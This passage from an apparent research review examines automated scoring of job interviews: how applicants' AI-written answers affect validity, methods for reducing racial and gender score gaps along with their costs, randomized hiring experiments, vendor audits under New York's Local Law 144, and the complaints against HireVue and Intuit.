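Every study in this section appeared by mid-2023, and most of the answers were given before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Applicants can now ask a language model to write an answer, which they can read aloud in a recorded interview. According to Campion's review, unsupervised remote assessments may be open to cheating and any text from a candidate may be AI-generated, which raises more questions than research has so far answered.

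The effect on validity depends on who uses AI and how much it helps. If it raised everyone's score by the same amount, neither the ranking nor the validity would change. If it gave everyone an equally good answer, the scores would predict nothing.

The situation in between may be the most realistic. Suppose unaided scores correlate .24 with performance and half of the applicants use AI, which has nothing to do with how well they would work. Suppose also that every AI answer scores one standard deviation above the average unaided answer. The correlation across all applicants is then:

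(.5 × .24) / √(.5 + .25) = .14

The numerator is smaller because only half of the scores still carry information about performance. In the denominator, .5 is the variance that remains within the unaided half, and the gap between the two halves adds .25.

This figure understates the harm to a shortlist. Of 100 applicants, about eight who wrote their own answers would score above the AI users. If the employer shortlisted 20, the other 12 places would go to AI users chosen in effect at random, because their scores would be identical. The employer would also pass over most of the applicants who wrote their own answers, including many good ones.

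Some findings above suggest that AI-written answers would score well. BERT's scores for managers' emails rose strongly with length, and a language model can produce a long, complete reply in seconds. The federal employer's software overrated essays that used the right leadership vocabulary but gave weak examples. Before applicants could have AI write their answers, a long, well-organized answer at least showed that they could write one.

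AI help could also narrow group differences that come from fluency, such as part of the gap for Amazon employees who had lived mostly outside English-speaking countries. It might widen other differences if some groups have better tools or feel freer to use them.

Checking agreement with human raters wouldn't reveal a loss of validity, because raters may also give the same polished answers high scores. An employer would have to compare scores with job performance again, using recent hires. It could also have some applicants answer similar questions under supervision and see whether their scores drop.

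## Reducing group differences in scores and what it costs

Developers can train a scoring model to reduce score gaps between groups. HireVue did this with its fifteen competency models, and Amazon did it with one of the two models behind its simulation scores. This usually makes the scores somewhat less accurate, and researchers disagree about how much of the lost accuracy matters.

### Why accuracy and similar pass rates conflict

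If two groups differ in average performance ratings, the model that predicts those ratings best will usually score the groups differently. Narrowing the gap in scores then makes the predictions less accurate. Personnel psychologists call this the validity–diversity trade-off.

The trade-off is more severe for cognitive ability tests than for interviews. If a fifth of White applicants pass, meeting the four-fifths rule would require reducing the Black–White gap by 0.64 standard deviations on a typical ability test, but by only 0.08 on a typical structured interview.

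*Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) simulated hiring with five measures, including an ability test and a structured interview. Raising the required adverse impact ratio from .3 to .7 lowered the correlation with job performance from .48 to .37. The loss was smaller when the groups differed less on the measures.

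One way to handle the trade-off is Pareto-optimization, in which the developer finds the scoring formulas where improving either accuracy or the group gap would worsen the other, and the employer picks one. Rupp, Song and Strah (2020), in *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off*, examine whether this method is practical and legally defensible. Olenick and Somaraju, in *On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration*, argue that comparing accuracy with group gaps in this way still underestimates the benefits of diversity.

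### Removing features in batches

*New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) tests two methods on real interviews. All five authors worked for HireVue.

Iterative predictor removal deletes features that contribute a lot to group gaps relative to their influence on the scores. Booth and colleagues deleted whatever revealed gender, whether or not it helped prediction. Rottman and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

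1. Fit a ridge regression to all the features and score everyone.
2. Find the highest-scoring group by race, gender and age, and measure how far each other group falls below it.
3. For each feature and each pair of groups, divide the feature's contribution to the gap by its influence on the scores.
4. Add up each feature's ratios, giving more weight to pairs with larger gaps.
5. Delete the 100 features with the highest totals, refit the model and start again.

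For a feature j with weight wⱼ, the ratio in the third step is:

wⱼ × (average in higher-scoring group − average in lower-scoring group) / (|wⱼ| × SDⱼ)

The size of the weight cancels out, leaving only its sign. The method is therefore as likely to remove a word that matters a great deal to the prediction as one that hardly matters, provided the groups differ equally in how often they use each word. In a ridge model, this ratio doesn't protect useful features as it is supposed to.

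### Penalizing the gap during training

Multipenalty optimization keeps all the features and changes their weights. It adds a third term to the ridge formula, so that the model minimizes:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ² + β Σₖ [(1/nₖ) Σ_{i∈Aₖ} ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ ŷᵢ]²

Here yᵢ is person i's performance rating and ŷᵢ is the model's score. The first two terms are ordinary ridge regression, with α in place of the earlier λ. In the third term, Aₖ is group k and nₖ is its size. This term squares the difference between each group's average score and the overall average, then adds up the squares. The developer sets β, which controls how much the gaps count.

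The group term includes applicants without performance ratings, so the penalty can reduce score gaps among all applicants, including those the employer rejected.

Suppose a sample of 100 people is split evenly between groups A and B and scored on two features, the share of long words and words about results. The features are uncorrelated across the whole sample, and each correlates .30 with performance. Both features and performance have a standard deviation of 1. Group A averages 0.6 higher on the share of long words, and group B averages 0.2 higher on words about results. Setting α to zero isolates the new term.

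Without a penalty, both weights are 0.30, and group A scores 0.12 points higher (0.30 × 0.6 − 0.30 × 0.2). The squared errors add up to 82.0. With β = 500, keeping these weights would add a penalty of 3.6, because each group's average is 0.06 from the overall average (500 × 2 × 0.06²). The total would be 85.6. Changing the weights to 0.33 for results words and 0.21 for long words raises the sum of squared errors to 82.9 but cuts the penalty to 0.9, for a total of 83.8, the lowest possible.

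| Model | Weight, results words | Weight, long words | Correlation with performance | Group B's gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.30 | 0.30 | .42 | −0.29 |
| β = 500 | 0.33 | 0.21 | .41 | −0.15 |
| β = 4,500 | 0.35 | 0.14 | .39 | −0.03 |
| Long words deleted | 0.30 | 0 | .30 | 0.20 |

The weaker penalty halves the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, and the stronger one nearly closes it. Both penalties give more weight to the feature that favors group B, which partly makes up for the reduced weight on long words. Deleting long words reduces accuracy much more and leaves a gap in the other direction.

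The β values in Rottman and colleagues' paper range only from 0 to 100. With thousands of people in the error term, values that small would have almost no effect in the formula as printed, so their software presumably scaled the terms differently. A developer using the printed formula would therefore need to choose different β values.

### The test on applicants' interviews

Rottman and colleagues used recorded interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organization. Human raters had made the hiring decisions, and the organization later supplied performance ratings for 13,518 of those it hired. The models used 15,517 word features and 768 numbers from RoBERTa, but no voice or facial features.

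The researchers trained the models on a random 70% of the applicants and tested them on the other 30%. The table shows results for that 30%, except in the first row, which covers everyone with a performance rating. The reference groups are White applicants, men and people under 40.

| Model | Correlation with performance | Black (d) | Hispanic (d) | Asian (d) | 40 or older (d) | Women (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
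| Performance ratings themselves | | −0.44 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.33 | 0.06 |
| No adjustment | .556 | −0.62 | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.52 | 0.07 |
| 4,000 features removed | .418 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| β = 1 | .521 | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| β = 3 | .501 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| β = 100 | .482 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The unadjusted model's racial gaps were far larger than is typical for structured interviews, so the trade-off for interviews isn't always mild. The gaps were also larger than those in the performance ratings, mainly because the model's scores varied less than the ratings did. If a fifth of White applicants passed, the unadjusted scores would give Black applicants an adverse impact ratio of about .36. With β = 3, the ratio would be about .83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

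The penalty worked better than removing features. After 1,000 removals, the correlation with performance was .509 and the Black–White gap was still −0.34. The penalty with β = 3 gave nearly the same correlation and a gap of −0.13. Rottman and colleagues point out that removal either keeps a feature or drops it entirely, and that the refitted model still gains accuracy by reproducing group differences through the remaining features.

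If these correlations held for all applicants, people hired from the top fifth by unadjusted score would perform 0.78 standard deviations above the average applicant. The figure would be 0.70 with β = 3, 0.67 with β = 100, and 0.59 after 4,000 removals. An employer facing a large group difference in scores may find the drop from 0.78 to 0.70 acceptable.

The results held for people the models hadn't seen, but those people came from the same applicant pool. In HireVue's later field study, which is a harder test, a model trained with a penalty still scored Black maintenance applicants 0.20 standard deviations below White ones. Rottman and colleagues also inferred race with software, as HireVue did for the field study's training data, so the true racial gaps were probably somewhat larger.

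The correlation of .556 is surprisingly high, more than twice the average of .24 that Liff and colleagues found for HireVue's standard scores. Training directly on about 9,500 performance ratings for one kind of job probably helped. But the outcome was a single rating of "perceived instructor quality", and the paper doesn't say who gave it. If the raters responded to the same way of speaking that affected the model's scores, the correlation would overstate how well the model predicts good teaching.

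### Smaller score gaps and predictive bias

Narrowing the gap in scores doesn't narrow the gap in performance ratings, so it can create predictive bias, as it did in Rottman and colleagues' results. With the unadjusted model, Black teachers' ratings were about 0.13 standard deviations lower than those of White teachers with the same score. With either β = 100 or 4,000 removals, the difference was 0.42, almost the whole gap of 0.44 in ratings.

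Zhang and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose an employer wants the best-performing group of hires that still reaches a given adverse impact ratio, and the model can't use race when it scores people. The best ranking is then by:

expected performance + m × probability of belonging to the protected group

Both parts depend only on the applicant's features, and m grows as the required ratio gets stricter. The model in effect estimates each person's race from their answers and adds a bonus.

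The bonus can move a White applicant ahead of a Black applicant with higher expected performance. Suppose m is 0.5 and a Black applicant has an expected performance of 1.00, but her answers resemble those of most White applicants, so the estimated probability that she is Black is only .10. Her score is 1.05. Another applicant, who may be White, has an expected performance of 0.85 and an estimated probability of being Black of .60, and so ranks higher with a score of 1.15.

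In one simulation, an employer hired 30% of applicants and required a ratio of at least .7. More than a fifth of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected were rejected. Predictive bias was statistically significant in about 90% of the 4,320 simulation runs. A milder bias also appeared in hiring data from a Fortune 500 company where the groups' performance differed by only 0.11 standard deviations.

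The proof applies to flexible, nonlinear models. Zhang and colleagues say that a linear model does not develop predictive bias if none of its inputs has it. That condition is unlikely to hold when the inputs are thousands of individual words, and Rottman and colleagues' linear models did develop the bias.

### Rebalancing the training data

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, which is to change the examples a model learns from. The data came from 2,501 applicants for service jobs who had answered five recorded questions. The employer had passed 60% of White applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants to the next stage. The researchers duplicated data from successful Black and Hispanic applicants in the training set until all three groups had equal pass rates. They also tried versions that favored the Black and Hispanic applicants.

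Balancing the data barely changed the results for new applicants. When half of all applicants passed, the most accurate transcript model's Black–White ratio rose from .71 with the original data to .74 with the balanced data, and its Hispanic–White ratio rose from .63 to .65. The model matched the employer's decisions about 70% of the time with either dataset.

Even when minority applicants in the training data passed 1.4 times as often as White applicants, the ratio for all non-White applicants reached only about .79. Artificial applicants, made by blending the features of real ones, worked about as well as copies of real applicants. The model in this study predicted the employer's past screening decisions, so a small loss of accuracy isn't necessarily a loss of validity. A model that matched those decisions perfectly would also reproduce their adverse impact.

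### Changing a language model's instructions

A language-model scorer has no fitted weights for an employer to penalize, but the employer can change its instructions. The new instructions might target hedging, the use of phrases such as "I think" and "sort of". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote a confident and a hedged version of answers to 100 interview questions for software jobs, checked that the content was the same, and had seven language models score both.

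The confident answers averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.61. The models also tended to score hedging as a lack of knowledge. Meta's open-weight model Llama 70B rated seven of eleven confident interviews as showing at least a basic grasp of the technical material, but only two of eleven hedged ones.

The researchers tried three remedies, which reduced the penalty for hedging overall, but it persisted or grew in some models. They conclude that fixing the problem requires changes in how developers build models, not superficial changes to prompts. The models they tested were small even for 2025, so a current scorer may behave differently.

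This penalty probably creates only a small gender gap. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. If we assume that the hedged versions contained 50 more hedges per 1,000 words than the confident ones, and that the penalty is proportional to the rate of hedging, women would lose about 0.02 points more than men on average. Anyone who hedges a lot could lose far more.

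Other tests of instructions used written applications with identity cues. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) told two open-weight models not to discriminate, or that it was "very" important for race not to influence the decision, with "very" repeated up to four times. None of these instructions reliably removed the racial differences in hiring and admissions decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking models to explain their judgments helped some models but not others.

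An instruction that works in a simple test can also fail in actual use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), combinations of models and prompts that had shown no bias developed gaps of up to 12% in interview rates when researchers added details such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Tests of a scorer's exact prompt should therefore include the job description and any instruction about how selective to be. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates, so an instruction meant to help those groups could widen a gap.

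### Bias removed or information removed

A penalty that shrinks a score gap may remove either the effect of biased ratings or information about who does the job well. Rottman and colleagues accept that their data can't show which. They argue that if the gap in performance ratings comes from biased raters, the extra predictive bias is welcome because it shows that the scores no longer reproduce the raters' errors. If the gap reflects real differences in performance, the scores have become less accurate. Zhang and colleagues are more critical and call predictive bias "the definition of unfairness in selection science", though that definition assumes the performance measure is fair.

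*Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* (2026) found that standardizing how people evaluate recorded interviews reduced bias related to interviewees' sex, but not bias related to interviewees' other characteristics.

A correlation across all employees reflects both how well the scores separate strong from weak employees within each group and how well they reproduce differences between group averages. Rottman and colleagues' published figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation within groups. If race and age are treated as independent, it was about .53 without a penalty and .49 with β = 100. So besides bringing the group averages closer together, the penalty made the scores slightly worse at distinguishing people in the same group.

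If the whole gap in ratings was bias, and raters deducted the same amount from everyone in a lower-rated group, the unadjusted scores would correlate about .51 with the corrected ratings and the penalized scores about .49. If none of the gap was bias, the published correlations of .56 and .48 apply. On these assumptions, the strongest penalty lowers validity by between about .03 and .07, so even if the whole gap was bias, it makes the scores fairer but not more accurate.

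Better data could show which case is closer to the truth:

- **Outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion.** For teachers, this could be how much their students learn, allowing for differences between classes. If Black and White teachers with the same penalized score get the same results, the gap in ratings was probably bias. If their results differ as much as their ratings do, the penalty removed real information.
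- **Ratings of the same work with identity hidden.** Evaluators could judge lesson transcripts without knowing who taught the lesson. A gap that shrinks when they can't see or hear the teacher points to bias, although wording can still reveal a person's background.
- **Separate correlations for each group.** These would show directly whether a penalty makes the scores less useful for comparing people within a group. Bias could still affect the result if raters mark down people with stronger accents more heavily.

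Employers could collect the first kind of data most easily in jobs such as sales, where they already record results. Even sales figures need checking, since a manager may give some employees better territories.

### Group labels and the ban of 1991

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out adding points for one group or ranking applicants only against their own group. It is less clear whether developers may use group labels to train a model that then scores everyone by the same formula.

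Rottman and colleagues argue that their methods are permissible because they use applicants' group membership only to build the model, not to score anyone, so two people who give the same answers get the same score. Zhang and colleagues criticize the results but describe a close parallel with accepted practice. Test developers have long compared scores by group and then dropped questions or changed weights before using a test, and a penalty does this automatically.

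The argument against the penalty is that the developer chooses the weights partly for their effect on racial averages, which a critic could call altering results on the basis of race, only at an earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues' proof strengthens this argument because it shows that the ideal score under such a constraint includes a bonus for the estimated probability of belonging to a group. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) likewise conclude in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that techniques for removing bias from algorithms create challenges for antidiscrimination law.

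Both sides can find support in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because the results differed by race. The court ruled against the city but said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. A penalty applied before any applicant takes the interview looks more like this kind of design, while retraining a model after seeing current applicants' scores and then rescoring them looks more like what the city did.

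## Systems in use: hiring experiments, audits and complaints

Automated interviews change both how applicants are scored and which applicants finish the process. Comparing employers that do and don't use these systems can't isolate either effect, because the employers differ in other ways. Two research teams avoided this problem by randomly assigning real applicants to different kinds of interview.

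### Who finishes a recorded interview

For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, starting in April 2024. They received 3,296 applications. The researchers told applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly assigned the next step. One group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, a small group had to book a live Zoom interview, and the rest had to record answers to the same five questions. In the invitation to record, the researchers told applicants whether AI or the hiring team would assess their answers.

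| Next step | People invited | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview, all versions | 2,535 | 40% |
| Audio, assessed by people | 653 | 44% |
| Audio, assessed by AI | 643 | 42% |
| Video, assessed by people | 598 | 39% |
| Video, assessed by AI | 641 | 36% |

Clicking a link takes seconds, so any interview would lose some of these applicants. The live interview is a fairer comparison, and it kept many more people than the recorded ones even though applicants had to schedule it. Most of the loss came from the recorded format. Telling people that AI would assess them lowered completion by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

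To find out why, the researchers surveyed 606 people with suitable skills who said they would apply for these jobs. Those who read an invitation to a recorded interview rated the process less fair than those invited to a live one (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10). They also thought the employer had invited more of their competitors.

Women and men were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. The evidence that the format itself widened the gender gap is borderline (p = .055). There was no similar pattern by race. Recorded interviews deterred well-qualified applicants, as Avery and colleagues emphasize, but they deterred other applicants about as much. Among the top tenth by résumé score, completion fell from 92% with the link to 44% with a recording.

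### How software and recruiters scored the same interviews

The platform's software and four professional recruiters scored the 1,019 interviews in the main sample, regardless of which assessment the applicant had been told to expect. In most cases, one recruiter scored each interview. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the software used only transcripts.

The paper doesn't name the platform. But the software combines RoBERTa features with a record of which words occur, and uses ridge regression to score competencies on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert". This closely matches HireVue's method, so the results probably apply to that system or a very similar one.

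In the table, a positive d means the named group scored higher. The second group is almost entirely Black and Hispanic applicants, whom the researchers compared with White and Asian applicants combined.

| Measure | Software | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men (d) | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| Black and Hispanic applicants compared with White and Asian applicants (d) | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Men's share of the top quarter | 48% | 63% |
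| Black and Hispanic applicants' share of the top quarter | 37% | 30% |

Both columns cover the same interviews, so differences in who finished can't explain why the software and the recruiters disagreed. The recruiters may have reacted to voices and faces, which the software never received. The software may also have given women and minority applicants higher scores than their answers deserved. HireVue trains its models with a penalty on group differences. If this is the same system, that penalty could affect the gaps, although it is meant to bring group averages together.

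The recruiters may also have been unusual. Amazon's trained raters scored women 0.37 standard deviations higher than men, and the raters in one of the mock-interview studies also scored women higher. There were only four recruiters, so one or two people's habits could greatly affect the results.

Selecting the software's top quarter of candidates would raise a concern about adverse impact on men, although Avery and colleagues present its shortlists as more diverse. Men made up 59% of those who finished but 48% of that quarter, so they would pass at about 65% of the women's rate, below the four-fifths threshold. If the recruiters' top quarter were selected instead, women would pass at about 84% of the men's rate.

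The gender difference in reaching the recruiters' top quarter is larger when people who never finished the interview are included. About 42% of the men and 37% of the women invited to record an interview did so, a ratio of .88. Among those who finished, women were .84 times as likely as men to reach the top quarter, so an invited woman's chance of reaching it was about 74% of an invited man's (.88 × .84). An audit that includes only completed interviews would miss the difference in completion rates.

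The researchers also report that men made up 42% of the software's top tenth and 63% of the recruiters' top tenth. This comparison is misleading because the recruiters gave so many people the same score that their top tenth contained exactly the same people as their top quarter.

### Whether the scores predicted who found work

About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found around 80% of them. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome rose when the score was one standard deviation higher.

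| Outcome | People | Software | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | about 800 | 7.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Found work, if unemployed when applying | about 300 | 7.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Has a senior job title | about 600 | 6.1 points | −1.2 points |

The software's scores predicted all three outcomes, and the recruiters' scores clearly predicted only the first. When the researchers put both scores in the same model, the software's advantage was statistically significant at the 5% level only for seniority. Seniority is the least convincing outcome because many people with senior titles probably already had them when they applied. After the researchers accounted for experience, education, employment status and the job applied for, the software's 6.1 points fell to roughly 3.6, which was no longer significant. They also hadn't listed seniority as an outcome in advance.

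The results imply that the software's scores correlate about .14 with finding a new job, and the recruiters' scores about .08. A small part of this difference arises because each recruiter score reflects only one person's judgment. When all four recruiters scored the same 100 applicants, their scores correlated .66, and correcting for that unreliability raises the .08 to only about .10.

Avery and colleagues found other weaknesses in the recruiters' scores. Recruiters' scores for the first question correlated above .80 with their scores for each of the others, compared with about .5 for the software, so the later questions added little to the recruiters' predictions. Recruiters also gave higher scores as the day went on, and the scores they gave later in the day predicted new jobs less well.

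None of these outcomes measures job performance. Most applicants had to impress another interviewer to get a new job, so a score that is higher for polished answers could predict success in the job market without predicting good work. Some of the new employers may also have used the same software, in which case its scores would partly be predicting its own later scores.

One advantage of these results over most of the earlier validity evidence is that the applicants recorded their answers in 2024, when they could have used ChatGPT to prepare. The software's scores still carried some information about the applicants.

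If the software scored women too high, women should have had less success afterward than men with the same score. In the published regressions, men with an average score appeared about 6 percentage points more likely than women with that score to have a new job. Black and Hispanic applicants appeared about 3 percentage points less likely to have one than others with the same score. Each difference has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points, so these results don't settle whether the scores were biased. Discrimination by other employers could also produce such differences.

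### Interviews conducted by AI and scored by people

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI interviewer that speaks with applicants, working with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, the experiment randomized 67,056 applications. Of these, 53,660 were assigned to either the AI or a human interviewer, and the other applicants could choose between the two.

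Human recruiters scored every interview and made every hiring decision. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how well software scores answers, although people often cite it as evidence for "AI interviews" in general.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a 12% increase. The share of all applicants who started work was 18% higher with AI interviews, and the share still employed after a month was 17% higher. Among those who accepted an offer, people interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start work. This is evidence that recruiters had not simply lowered their standards. The revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

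The AI's interviews covered more topics on average and were more consistent, which probably gave recruiters better material to judge. But the recruiters weren't scoring blind, and in the human condition they scored only interviews they had conducted themselves, which could explain some of the difference in scores. They also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when the AI had asked the questions.

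This implies that the quality of an interview affects the quality of its automated score. A scoring model might do better with answers to well-chosen follow-up questions, but this would need testing because those answers would also be less uniform than the ones the model was trained on.

The experiment also included a survey in which 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. The survey measured how applicants felt they were treated, not whether men and women received fair scores. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study ended.

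### Four million applications screened with games

Experiments like these cover one employer or recruitment firm at a time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning, and a model for each job either recommended them or did not. The software did not score interviews, but the study shows how much people can miss if they look only at a vendor's overall figures.

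The table includes only the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race. The last two columns count jobs where a group's pass rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance, after correcting for the number of jobs tested.

| Group | Overall pass rate | Ratio to White rate | Share of tested jobs below four-fifths | Share of the group's applications sent to those jobs |
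|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | not reported |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | .97 | 0.8% | not reported |
| Asian | 53.3% | .91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | .90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

Overall, every group comfortably met the four-fifths rule, but about 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to jobs where their group fell below it. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, a news summary of the study, describes these as shares of applicants, but in the paper, 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such job.

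The affected jobs attracted about 490 applications each from Black people, compared with at most 200 on average across all the jobs tested. The difference is partly statistical because a gap of a given size is easier to detect when more people apply. Some jobs with fewer applicants may have had equally large gaps that the test couldn't detect. Bommasani and colleagues also excluded jobs where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they expect their results to understate the problem.

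Pooling applicants across employers can hide a gap that exists at every employer. Suppose one employer passes 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and a stricter employer passes 40% and 30%. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the White pass rate is .75 at both. If White applicants split evenly between the two employers and 80% of Black applicants apply to the more lenient one, the pooled pass rates are 60% for White applicants and 54% for Black applicants. The pooled ratio is .90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

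Pooled figures can also show a gap that neither employer has. This happens if each employer passes applicants of every race at the same rate, but Black applicants mostly apply to the stricter one. An employer therefore can't tell from a vendor's average across employers whether its own scores have adverse impact. Among HireVue's maintenance applicants, for example, the Black–White gap was much wider than the average across HireVue's employers.

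Pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from each model before using it, but the gaps still appeared among actual applicants. A correction that works on the training data, such as HireVue's penalty, may not work for later applicants.

The study didn't measure job performance or applicants' qualifications, so it can't show whether the models rejected people who would have done well.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were not recommended for any of them, more than if each decision had been independent. This could happen with interviews too, if many employers use the same communication model and it scores the same people wrongly each time. However, any accurate test would also reject weak applicants repeatedly. The researchers contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which repeated rejections matched chance, but its fictitious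 résumés were designed to be equally appealing to each employer. They differed too little in quality to cause many repeated rejections, so the comparison can't show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

### What New York City's audits report

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year and to publish a summary. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, which can include interview scoring.

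The published summary has to describe the data and give results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor reports each group's pass rate if the tool sorts people into pass and fail, or the share of each group that scored above the overall median if the tool produces a score. The auditor then calculates adverse impact ratios from these rates.

Using the median score as the cutoff makes audits of different tools comparable, but few employers pass half of their applicants. A racial gap as large as the one in human structured interviews satisfies the four-fifths rule if half of the White applicants pass, but violates it if only a fifth pass. An audit can therefore look acceptable even if the employer's actual shortlist would fail the rule.

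The law doesn't require auditors to report whether scores predict job performance or agree with trained raters. They also don't have to report results by age or disability, or error rates for the speech recognition that a text-only score depends on. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit that HireVue commissioned from Richard Landers covered reliability and validity in much more detail, but HireVue published it voluntarily.

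Auditors can also use data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's example appears to merge these data before calculating the ratios, which creates the pooling problem found in the Pymetrics records. They recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position.

The published audits aren't a representative sample, because employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether the law covers them. Enforcement was also weak at first. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that New York State's comptroller called the city's approach "ineffective" in December 2025. The city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement should lead to more published audits, but they still won't include the missing information about validity.

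### The complaints against HireVue

In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. EPIC alleged that the company's assessments of faces and voices were unfair to applicants and that the company had misled the public by denying that it used facial recognition. HireVue said it analyzed expressions but didn't identify people by their faces. The complaint drew attention to the lack of public evidence, but it didn't include a test of HireVue's scores against job performance. The commission doesn't have to act on such complaints, and it appears to have made no finding against HireVue.

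HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped including facial analysis in new assessments. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value, and it acknowledged public concern. Its staff later gave further reasons in the field study, including wider group differences in earlier models that used nonverbal behavior.

These reasons fit the independent evidence that facial features add little to scores based on words. But HireVue didn't publish a comparison of the same assessments with and without facial features, so outsiders can't check how much validity or fairness changed. The announcement was a business decision made under public pressure, and it doesn't confirm EPIC's allegations.

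The second complaint is about a promotion at Intuit, a financial software company. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, announced in March 2025 that it, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others had filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives the employee's account. D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman, had worked seasonally for Intuit since 2019 and received bonuses and positive feedback. In 2024, she applied to become a seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform. She asked for captions written by a person. Intuit allegedly told her that the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions.

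Intuit rejected her. She later received feedback, which she believed HireVue's software had generated, advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". According to the complaint, speech recognition was likely to mistranscribe her and lower her score, and it also works less well for speakers of Indigenous dialects of English.

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

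Whether software scored the interview is therefore in dispute. If it didn't, transcription errors couldn't have lowered D.K.'s score, but the complaint about missing captions would still apply. If software was used, investigators could compare her recording with the transcript and have people rate her answers. The complaint contains no transcript or score from the interview. It relies on general research, including a study in which speech recognition systems got about half of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers' words wrong.

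That research still points to a gap in the evidence on interview scoring. Hickman and colleagues found that transcription errors had little effect on score differences by race, gender or first language, but the errors they studied were much less severe. Errors that have little effect on a model's scores when one word in ten is wrong may have a larger effect when half the words are wrong.

No ruling by either agency appears to be public, so D.K.'s claims remain allegations.

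### Laws that affect what researchers can learn

Illinois has regulated AI analysis of video interviews since 2020. Employers must tell applicants that they use AI, explain in general terms how it works, and get consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days. Deletion protects privacy but prevents researchers from rescoring the interview later.

Under an amendment that took effect in 2022, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of the video to decide who advances to an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and don't advance, and of those hired. An employer whose recruiters also review the scores may not have to report anything. The reports don't cover gender or include the scores, so they can show racial or ethnic differences in outcomes but not what caused them.

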